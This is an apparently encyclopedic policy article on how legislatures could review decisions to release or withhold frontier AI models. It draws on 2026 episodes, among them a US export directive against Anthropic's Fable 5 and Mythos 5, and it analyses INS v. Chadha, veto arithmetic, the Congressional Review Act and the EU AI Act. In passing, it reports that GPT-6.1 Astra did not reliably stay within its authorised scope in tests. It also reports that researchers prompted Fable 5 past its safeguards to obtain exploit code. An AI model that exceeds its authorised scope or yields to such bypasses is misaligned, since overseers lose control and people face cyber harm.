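# Legislative review of decisions to release or withhold AI systems

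## Who decides today whether an AI model is released

Legislative review lets a parliament or congress approve or overturn a decision to release or withhold a particular AI model. The US Congress has comparable powers over arms sales and federal regulations, but none designed for AI models. Some lawmakers and policy analysts want to change that. The question became practical in June 2026, when the US government ordered a company to cut off access to a finished model and then negotiated the terms of its return.

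Release here means any step that makes a model available outside the company that developed it, such as a public launch, access for a few chosen customers, or publication of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let others download and run it. Withholding means keeping a finished model from some or all users. Most disputes concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use.

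In the United States, the developer decides by default. No federal statute requires a company to release a model or to ask permission before doing so. When officials intervened in 2026, they used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, or acted without any formal power.

### Four kinds of decision

A legislature that wanted a say would first have to settle which of these it meant to review:

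- **A government blocks a model.** On June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone.
- **A government clears a model.** On June 30 the department withdrew that order, and both models came back the next day.
- **A developer withholds a model.** In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned for October.
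- **A developer releases a model.** On June 9 Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public, three days before the order.

A government order blocking a model's release is the easiest decision for legislators to overturn, because it is a specific official document and cancelling it roughly restores the earlier situation. Overturning a clearance is harder in practice. People may already rely on the model by the time legislators vote, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. When a developer acts alone, there is no official decision to overturn. Legislators could forbid a launch, which is a contentious but familiar kind of regulation. To reverse a developer's refusal to release a model, they would have to make the company supply something it considers unsafe or unready.

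### Two refusals by developers

The events of 2026 began on April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and chose not to release it to the general public. In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". The most important capability was in computer security. The model had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic gave access to a small group of partners, under a programme named Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. Amazon's cloud business offered the model to selected organisations from the same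 day as a "gated research preview" (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a developer withholding a model. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal account that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On this account, OpenAI was concerned about what the model did by itself, whereas Anthropic had worried about what people would do with Mythos Preview. In both cases the company ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision, and a customer or official who disagreed had no body to appeal to.

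### Executive Order 14409

The Mythos announcement changed attitudes in Washington. President Trump had planned to sign a broad order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can revoke it.

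*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary pre-release review. Agencies had 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals-intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the release to partners, although several press accounts described them as running up to public release.

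Under the widely quoted section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department took two models out of use. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the government's conduct a "stark contradiction" of the order in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That seems fair as a political charge, but the disclaimer is legally narrower than it sounds. It limits only what section 3 itself authorises, while section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under statute and adds that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Commerce therefore did not need section 3 to act, and Anthropic could not have relied on section 3(c) to sue.

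### The directive of June 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to Glasswing partners doing defensive security work. On June 12, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country and including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter contained no specifics about the security concern. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), puts the deadline for complying at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

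A report by researchers at Amazon led to the letter. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This finding deserves somewhat less weight because Anthropic was testing its own product in the middle of a dispute. Still, Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

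Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 he exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and access returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases by Anthropic's count, but it also raised more false alarms on ordinary coding work. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's public comment that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with a system that has no licensing.

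As conditions of the approval, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter included no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

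### The legal power, and who could contest it

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access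 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the episode as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Both grounds can be challenged. The regulation applies to a defined list of countries, but the directive covered every foreigner. A more basic problem is that there may have been no export at all. When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, they get an answer back, but the weights stay on the server. BIS itself said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that BIS lacks that power now.

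Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation, so access may gradually leak the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay anticipates this argument and gives a reason to doubt it. Existing rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing that code an export, it is not obvious why the possibility of distillation should make a chat session one.

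An Anthropic customer, rather than Anthropic itself, challenged the directive in court. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute. Anthropic was the more obvious plaintiff because it was already in court over a government-wide ban on its products (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026), but it objected publicly, complied and negotiated instead.

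Legion had almost no other argument available. The Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts actions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency in court. That leaves plaintiffs mainly with claims that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, so there was no longer a ban for a judge to suspend.

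### GPT-5.6 and the request that was not an order

On June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the launch "at their request". Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had raised concerns. The Information reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, as summarised in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the news on social media with the words "Bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

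Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's position. OpenAI also wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer networks. It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement was, because OpenAI agreed two weeks after a competitor lost its two newest models in an afternoon. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the executive order, S&P Global (2026) reported. His remark suggests that officials saw the June directive as useful leverage over the next company, though it does not prove that anyone threatened OpenAI.

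The government in effect held back GPT-5.6 and then cleared it, but the public record contains a company blog post and press reports rather than an order. A statute that let Congress review "orders restricting a model" would therefore not have covered this case.

### What Congress learned

Members of Congress learned about the June directive in much the same way as the public. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick, relying on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts. In their letter, which the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) published, they asked him twelve questions, including what evidence supported the finding of risk, whether other models had the same capability, what would get the restriction lifted and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section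 4817 requires before the government lists an emerging technology.

Kessler partly answered this question at the July hearing. He said that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter does not need one. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call, a reference to a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that researchers from the same unit tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evaluation.

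On August 3 five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials. They asked for the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, the criteria for lifting a restriction and the means of appeal, and they wanted answers within 30 days. One of the signers, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which suggests that even he had not been given this information. In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the senators argued that an administration that uses powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress "fully apprised". In the same weeks the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the executive order called for and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress responded by calling for hearings, mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

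### What it takes to pass a law

Congress can embarrass an official with letters and hearings, but to cancel an order it ordinarily has to make a law. A member of the House of Representatives (435 seats) or the Senate (100 seats) introduces a bill, and a committee examines it. Most bills go no further. Both chambers must then pass the same text by a majority of those voting. In the Senate, opponents can usually prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it, so a contested bill tends to need 60 supporters rather than 51.

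The bill then goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or veto it by sending it back with his objections. If he signs it, it becomes law. If he does neither, it also becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented him from returning it, in which case it lapses. A vetoed bill fails unless two-thirds of those voting in each chamber pass it again, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

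Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and then goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. Once enacted, it has the same force as any other law. Joint resolutions that propose constitutional amendments are an exception, because they don't go to the president. Congress tends to use joint resolutions for a single, specific purpose, such as striking down one regulation, which makes them the natural form for a vote on one AI model.

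The veto matters most when Congress is reviewing a decision by the president's own administration. If a majority in Congress had wanted to make Fable 5 available again in June, it would have had to send a measure to the president whose commerce secretary had just signed the directive. If he had vetoed it, overriding him would have taken a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A measure to block a model that the administration had cleared would face the same obstacle.

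## The forms a congressional override can take and the votes each needs

For about half a century, when Congress gave the executive branch a new power, it often added a clause that let one chamber, both chambers or even a single committee vote to cancel a particular use of that power. The president could not veto the cancellation. By one count, Congress wrote 295 of these procedures, called legislative vetoes, into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975. Under a law with a one-chamber veto, a simple majority of the House could have restored access to Fable 5 in June, even if the president objected.

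### INS v. Chadha

The Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended the practice, at least as a matter of law. Jagdish Rai Chadha had come to the United States on a student visa and stayed after it expired in 1972. Immigration law allowed the attorney general to suspend the deportation of someone who had lived in the country for seven years, had good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In June 1974 an immigration judge found that Chadha qualified. The attorney general had to report each suspension to Congress, and either chamber could overrule it.

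The House took a year and a half to act. On December 16, 1975, three days before its deadline, it voted to deport six of the 340 people on a list, including Chadha. Members had no printed copy of the resolution, held no debate and took no recorded vote. They relied only on a statement by Representative Eilberg, chair of the immigration subcommittee, that the six had not met the legal requirements, particularly on hardship. The Court noted that a year earlier he had told a colleague that a similar resolution confirmed the attorney general's plans, when it in fact overruled him.

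Chief Justice Burger, writing for six of the nine justices, held that the House had no power to do this. He reasoned that any action that is legislative in effect must meet the two requirements for making a law, which are passage by both chambers (bicameralism) and submission to the president (presentment). He found the House's vote legislative because it altered "the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside Congress. The vote meant that Chadha, who had been allowed to stay, had to leave. Once Congress has delegated a decision, it must accept the result until it passes a new law. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in a few matters, such as impeachment and the confirmation of officials, but not in reviewing executive decisions. A House resolution cancelling the June directive would also have changed Anthropic's legal duties, so it would have been void.

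Justice Powell agreed that Chadha should win but thought the majority had gone further than it needed to. He objected that the House had acted as a court, deciding whether six particular people met a legal standard without giving them a lawyer or a hearing, and without being bound by any rules of its own. Powell thought legislators were most accountable when they made general rules, and that individuals who depended on their votes were exposed to "the tyranny of a shifting majority". A vote on one AI model comes close to this, because members would be deciding whether one company's product was safe enough, and nothing would oblige them to hear the company first. Sending the resolution to the Senate and the president would satisfy Burger, but not obviously Powell. The majority left open whether Congress could deport a named person by passing an ordinary law.

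Justice White dissented on practical grounds. He thought the Court had left Congress with a "Hobson's choice" between the hopeless task of writing statutes detailed enough to cover every future case and handing policy to unelected officials. He also thought the majority was inconsistent to require that a cancellation pass both chambers, since agencies issue regulations with the force of law that never do. Burger answered that an agency acts within statutory limits that courts can enforce, whereas nothing comparable restrains a single chamber. That is a decent legal answer, but White's practical point still describes the AI problem rather well. Congress cannot write precise standards for models that do not exist yet, and the June directive shows what officials can do when they have broad power instead.

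### Attempts to get around the ruling

Two weeks after *Chadha*, in *Consumers Union v. FTC*, the Court affirmed without an opinion that a veto by both chambers was also invalid, even over the rules of an independent agency. Congress therefore cannot bypass the president by having both chambers vote for a veto, or by giving AI review to an independent commission.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court considered a law that gave the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), power to determine budget cuts. It held that he could not carry out the law because Congress could remove him. On this reasoning, an AI testing office inside Congress could study models and advise members, but it could not clear or block a model. In the Metropolitan Washington Airports case of 1991, the Court also rejected a board that Congress had created with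 a veto over the body that ran Washington's airports. The board consisted of nine members of Congress, nominally serving as individual airport users. The Court would likewise reject a committee of senators with the final say on model releases.

Congress kept writing legislative vetoes anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) cites a count of nearly 1,000 more between the ruling and the end of 2013, which seems to include clauses re-enacted every year in spending bills. Agencies sometimes obey these vetoes because they need the goodwill of the committees that fund them. This informal pressure would be an unreliable basis for AI policy, since a company hurt by a veto could sue and no court would enforce the veto.

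Drafters face a worse risk, because courts have generally struck out an invalid legislative veto and left the rest of the statute in force. If Congress gave Commerce a clear power to block models on condition that either chamber could cancel a block, a lawsuit would probably remove the condition and leave Commerce with the power. Congress can guard against this by stating in the statute that the blocking power ends if a court strikes down the veto.

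### Notification and waiting periods

The lawful options all assume that an agency makes a formal decision about a model. The Commerce Department already claims the power to block a model. A power to clear models would matter only if Congress first required developers to get permission, because otherwise they could release models without it.

The weakest option is notification. A statute names the official who must report, the committees that receive the report, the deadline and the contents. The agency's decision takes effect immediately and stands if Congress does nothing, so a blocked model stays blocked and a cleared one can be released. In June, such a requirement could still have made Lutnick answer, in writing and within days, the questions that House members had to send him by letter.

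A report-and-wait rule delays a decision for a fixed period, after which it takes effect unless Congress acts. The Court approved this method in *Chadha* itself, citing the law that sends federal court rules to Congress before they take effect. Congress used such a pause in 1973 to stop proposed rules of evidence, which it later rewrote.

The delay suits a clearance better than a block. Keeping a model in-house for another 45 days, say, while waiting for clearance costs the developer money but is otherwise harmless. If an order to block has to wait, the model remains in use for those 45 days even though the government has told Congress it is dangerous. Congress could let the block take effect immediately and review it afterwards, but the Congressional Research Service points out that a waiting rule under which the action takes full effect at once is really just a reporting rule.

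The length of the wait also depends on whether the statute counts calendar days or only days on which Congress is in session, since 45 session days can stretch over several months. Under the Russia Sanctions Review Act of 2017, the wait starts at 30 days. If Congress passes a resolution of disapproval in that time, the wait continues while the president considers it, and continues again after a veto so that Congress can try to override it. This prevents an administration from acting between the vote and the veto. Whether these extensions are constitutional is unsettled, because Congress is lengthening the delay by its own action.

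Appeals courts have disagreed about similar cases. One rejected a revised version of the airports board whose only power was to delay decisions at its discretion. Two others upheld a law that pauses work on a disputed government contract while the Comptroller General reviews it, partly because the agency could go ahead in an emergency. For AI models, a fixed wait with an emergency exception looks legally safest.

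### Disapproval and approval

Under a disapproval procedure, the decision stands unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The procedure has the same effect on the model as a waiting rule if Congress does nothing, but it also guarantees a chance to vote.

Expedited procedures are special rules for handling an override resolution inside each chamber. They typically fix the resolution's wording in advance, give the committee a deadline, take the resolution away from the committee if it misses the deadline, and limit debate and amendments. The limit on debate matters most in the Senate, because it removes the usual need for 60 votes to end debate. Either chamber can later change its own rules without the other's agreement.

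None of this removes the president's veto, so Congress normally still needs two-thirds of both chambers to disapprove a decision by his own officials. The Congressional Research Service lists some circumstances in which disapproval can succeed with fewer votes. A new president may be happy to cancel his predecessor's decision, or the decision may come from a body whose policy the president does not control. He may also judge that a veto would do him too much political damage. A change of president is the least useful of these for AI, because few models will still be at the frontier when the next president takes office. The threat of political damage seems more promising, particularly where blocking a model has cut off many paying customers.

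An approval procedure reverses the default, so the decision has no effect until Congress enacts a resolution approving it. If Congress does nothing, a model proposed for blocking stays available and a model proposed for clearance stays unreleased. The veto hardly matters, because the president would be vetoing something his own administration had asked for. Either chamber can stop the decision by voting no or by never voting.

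It is disputed whether Congress may attach this condition to powers that an agency already has. The main debate concerns the REINS Act, a bill that would require Congress to approve every major federal regulation before it takes effect. The bill has passed the House but never become law, so no court has ruled on it. Its defenders argue that an approval resolution goes through both chambers and the president, as *Chadha* requires, and that a chamber that withholds approval is only declining to legislate. Opponents reply that if one chamber can block a lawfully issued rule by refusing to act, it has in effect a one-chamber veto.

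Whether one chamber can block an agency's action may depend on whether the agency is making a decision or only proposing one. An AI statute could let Commerce restrict a model for, say, 30 days in an emergency and treat any longer restriction as a request to Congress. Commerce could not impose the longer restriction on its own, so there would be no decision for a chamber to veto. Congress would also have to narrow the authority that Commerce claimed in June under the Export Control Reform Act, or officials could keep using it and ignore the new procedure.

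Approval procedures also take up legislators' time, as the history behind Chadha's case shows. Before 1940, a deportable immigrant could stay only if Congress passed a private law for him. In 1937 one member complained that the House had spent five and a half hours on four such bills without disposing of any. In 1948 Congress began requiring both chambers to approve each suspension of deportation. Within about a year the House Judiciary Committee called this "not workable", because the attorney general was sending thousands of cases a year. There are far fewer frontier models, so volume alone would probably not make an approval procedure for them unworkable. Volume could become a problem if every update to a model counted as a new release.

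Congress can make an approval or disapproval procedure less strict by combining the two. Under some existing laws, a decision cannot take effect for a set period unless Congress approves it sooner, which lets uncontroversial decisions go ahead early.

### Expiry and spending limits

Congress can also act on the agency's power as a whole rather than on individual decisions. A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. If Congress does nothing, Commerce can no longer block models after that date, and existing blocks also end unless the statute preserves them. The wording matters even more for clearances. If the duty to get permission expires, developers can release models without it. If the duty remains and only the agency's power to grant permission expires, nobody can lawfully release anything, which presumably no drafter would intend.

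Renewing the power requires a new law, so a majority in either chamber can end it by refusing to pass one. This gives Congress leverage over how officials behave in the year or two before the power expires. But letting it expire is a poor remedy for one bad decision, because the deadline may be years away and Congress would have to give up the power to stop dangerous models to allow the release of a safe one.

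Congress can set spending limits in the annual bills that fund the government, by adding a clause that bars Commerce from using any of its money to enforce a particular order. The president can veto the bill, but he then loses the rest of the department's funding, so the clause is harder to resist than a separate resolution. If Congress adds no such clause, the decision stands. The clause normally lasts a year, and the order remains legally in force even though no one can enforce it, so a cautious company might well keep its model switched off. To block a clearance, Congress could refuse to fund the office that issues permits, but that stops a release only where the law requires a permit.

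### The count in the new Congress

The table gives the votes needed if every seat is filled and every member votes. The vice president breaks ties in the Senate and would usually side with the administration, so the table lists a Senate majority as 51 votes.

| Procedure | The government blocks a model | The government clears a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill, president signs | 218 representatives and usually 60 senators make it available again | 218 and usually 60 keep it back |
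| Disapproval procedure, president signs | 218 and 51 make it available again | 218 and 51 keep it back |
| Ordinary bill or disapproval procedure, president vetoes | It stays blocked unless 290 and 67 override him | It goes out unless 290 and 67 override him |
| Approval procedure, president supports the decision | The block needs 218 and 51; a majority against it in either chamber, or no vote, ends it | The release needs 218 and 51; a majority against it in either chamber, or no vote, stops it |

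An expedited procedure lowers the number of senators needed from 60 to 51 only when the president is willing to sign. If the president defends the decision, the procedure still guarantees a prompt vote but does not change the two-thirds requirement.

The Congress that sits from January 2027 is a good test of these numbers because it pairs large Democratic majorities with a Republican president. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* puts the Democrats at 260 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after a Minnesota recount settled on December 3. Two Louisiana seats were going to runoffs on December 12, which Republicans were favoured to win. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) had put the House figure one lower in late November and called the result the party's largest majority in an election since 1990.

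Even so, the Democrats are 30 representatives and 11 senators short of overriding a veto. If they all voted together, they would need about one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Senate Republicans. Winning both runoffs would reduce the House gap only to 28. They are also four votes short of the 60 needed to end Senate debate on an ordinary bill. With a disapproval procedure, they could at least send the president a resolution without any Republican help and make him veto it in public.

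Under an approval procedure, the same majorities would let Democrats block any decision in either chamber, even if they lost 42 of their own members in the House or five in the Senate. But Congress would have to create the procedure by statute, which the president could also veto. If Congress cannot override his veto on a single decision, it is unlikely to override one to take a whole class of decisions away from him.

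Congress could, however, offer the president something in return. Herbert Hoover proposed congressional review in 1929 to obtain the power to reorganise the government, and Franklin Roosevelt accepted legislative vetoes in exchange for wartime authority. The present administration's legal claim over remote access to models is weak, and Congress could strengthen it in exchange for a right of approval. Congress could also put the procedure in a bill that the president badly wants. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties were trying this with chip exports in late 2026, when they sought to add provisions from the AI OVERWATCH Act and other bills to the annual defence bill.

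### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already gives Congress one general procedure for disapproving agency rules. Before a new rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both chambers and to the Comptroller General. Congress then has 60 days, not counting long recesses, to start a special procedure for disapproving it. In the Senate, 30 members can force a resolution out of committee after 20 days, and debate on it is limited to ten hours. The House has no equivalent shortcut. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no force, and the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form without a new statute.

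The Act defines "rule" more broadly than the word suggests. It borrows the Administrative Procedure Act's definition, which covers agency statements with future effect that carry out, interpret or set law or policy. It then excludes rules of particular applicability, rules about agency management or personnel, and internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders.

In May 2026 GAO applied this definition to AI export policy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule that Congress could review.

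Commerce argued that it had only announced the start of a process and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepted the first point and found that the rescission was not yet reviewable, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. But the decision not to enforce the rule applied to every exporter, was final, and removed obligations that companies would otherwise have had. GAO therefore concluded that Commerce should have submitted the press release to Congress.

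Six days later, Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Under Senate practice, printing such an opinion starts the time period for a disapproval resolution. The president would have had little reason to sign that resolution, since it would have cancelled one of his own administration's policies.

The opinion is useful for AI policy because it shows that officials cannot avoid the Act by announcing a general policy informally. By the same reasoning, the Act might cover the administration's unpublished framework for voluntary review. GAO has treated Federal Reserve supervisory letters as rules because they pushed banks to change how they operated, and a document setting out what the government expects of every frontier developer before a launch seems similar. The framework would qualify only if an agency had issued it. Executive Order 14409 itself is not covered because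 the president is not an agency under the Act.

Congress almost certainly gets no special vote on the June 12 directive, because the Act doesn't cover rules of particular applicability. GAO defines these as rules addressed to an identified entity, about what that entity may do, in light of facts specific to it. Commerce's letter to Anthropic fits every part of that definition. The letter placed a legal duty only on Anthropic, though someone could argue that in practice it governed every foreign user of the two models. Commerce could also say that a licensing decision is an order, not a rule, which would put the directive outside the Act too. The partial exemption of June 26 and the clearance of June 30 fall outside the Act for the same reasons.

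The Act therefore covers general policies about AI but not the decisions about particular models that caused the trouble in 2026. Congress could amend the Act to include those decisions or write a separate procedure for them, but it would then be voting on cases involving named companies.

### Laws aimed at one company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish an identified person or group without a trial. Powell cited this ban in *Chadha* as another sign that the framers did not want legislatures judging individuals. The ban applies even to a measure that both chambers pass and the president signs. A law that names a company violates the ban only if it also punishes the company. To decide whether it does, courts ask whether the burden resembles a traditional punishment, whether the law reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress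 meant to punish.

The most relevant precedent is the ban on products from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove them, fearing that the Russian government could use them to get into federal computers. Congress then included a broader ban in the annual defence bill that named the company. Kaspersky sued, claiming among other things that this ban was a bill of attainder, and lost in the district court and on appeal, as Justia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018) summarises.

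The trial judge found that the law removed a perceived risk and only incidentally cost Kaspersky a small source of revenue, according to Federal News Network. On appeal, Judge David Tatel called the ban "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere", Courthouse News reported. He noted that the company could still sell to everyone else. He did not rule out that Congress might one day brand a company disloyal so severely that it amounted to punishment.

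A resolution that stopped a company from offering a model to anyone would be harder to defend than the Kaspersky ban, because it would close a market to the company instead of only ending the government's own purchases, and the lost revenue could be enormous. Congress would still have a plausible case if it acted to prevent a specific danger, relied on an agency's technical findings and allowed the model back once the developer had fixed the problem. Angry speeches about the company would weaken that case, because a court might read them as evidence that Congress wanted to punish it. A statute could at least keep accusations out of the law itself by requiring every resolution to use fixed wording that only names the decision and disapproves it.

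The limit matters only when Congress cancels a clearance, because that resolution imposes a burden on the developer, who could challenge it in court as punishment. Cancelling a government block lifts a burden instead, so Congress is on firmer constitutional ground when it votes to release a model that officials have blocked.

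## How review works in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act gives officials an explicit power to take an AI model off the market, which no US statute does. The European Parliament helped write the Act but has no vote on how officials use that power. The United Kingdom has not created such a power. Its Parliament has long-established procedures for voting on ministers' rules but very rarely overturns one.

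### The Commission's power over models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* describes this jurisdiction as exclusive, meaning national regulators cannot enforce these rules. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

The Commission can start by requesting documents and information from a model's provider under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Article 93 sets no such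 condition for withdrawal or recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate.

Refusing a measure the Commission has requested is one of the grounds on which it can fine a provider. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The provider can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. Anthropic's June commitments to the US Commerce Department were of a similar kind.

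It is less clear how early the Commission can act. Stan writes that it can evaluate models before release. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing unless the model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission mostly acts after a launch. Developers don't need its permission to release a model, so there is no approval to overturn.

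Members of the European Parliament who disliked a decision under Article 93 could question the commissioner responsible or hold a hearing. Parliament could ask the EU's top court to annul the decision, but only on the ground that it was unlawful. Parliament could also dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that would be out of proportion to a dispute about one model.

MEPs also could not reverse the decision by passing a law on their own, because only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation. For example, the Council of the EU recorded that Parliament voted on June 16, 2026, to adopt a compromise amendment to a package of changes to the AI Act. The Commission had written the original proposal, and the Council, where national governments vote, also had to agree. If a majority of MEPs wanted a blocked model back, they would have to ask the Commission to propose a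 law overturning its own decision.

### Parliament's right to object

The European Parliament can veto delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes to update or fill in parts of a law. The most important ones for AI concern the threshold at which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk and its developer takes on extra duties. The AI Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission change that figure as the technology develops.

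The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. Once the Commission has notified a delegated act, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one stops the act. If both say early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner. At any time, either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such acts, though acts already in force remain in force. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

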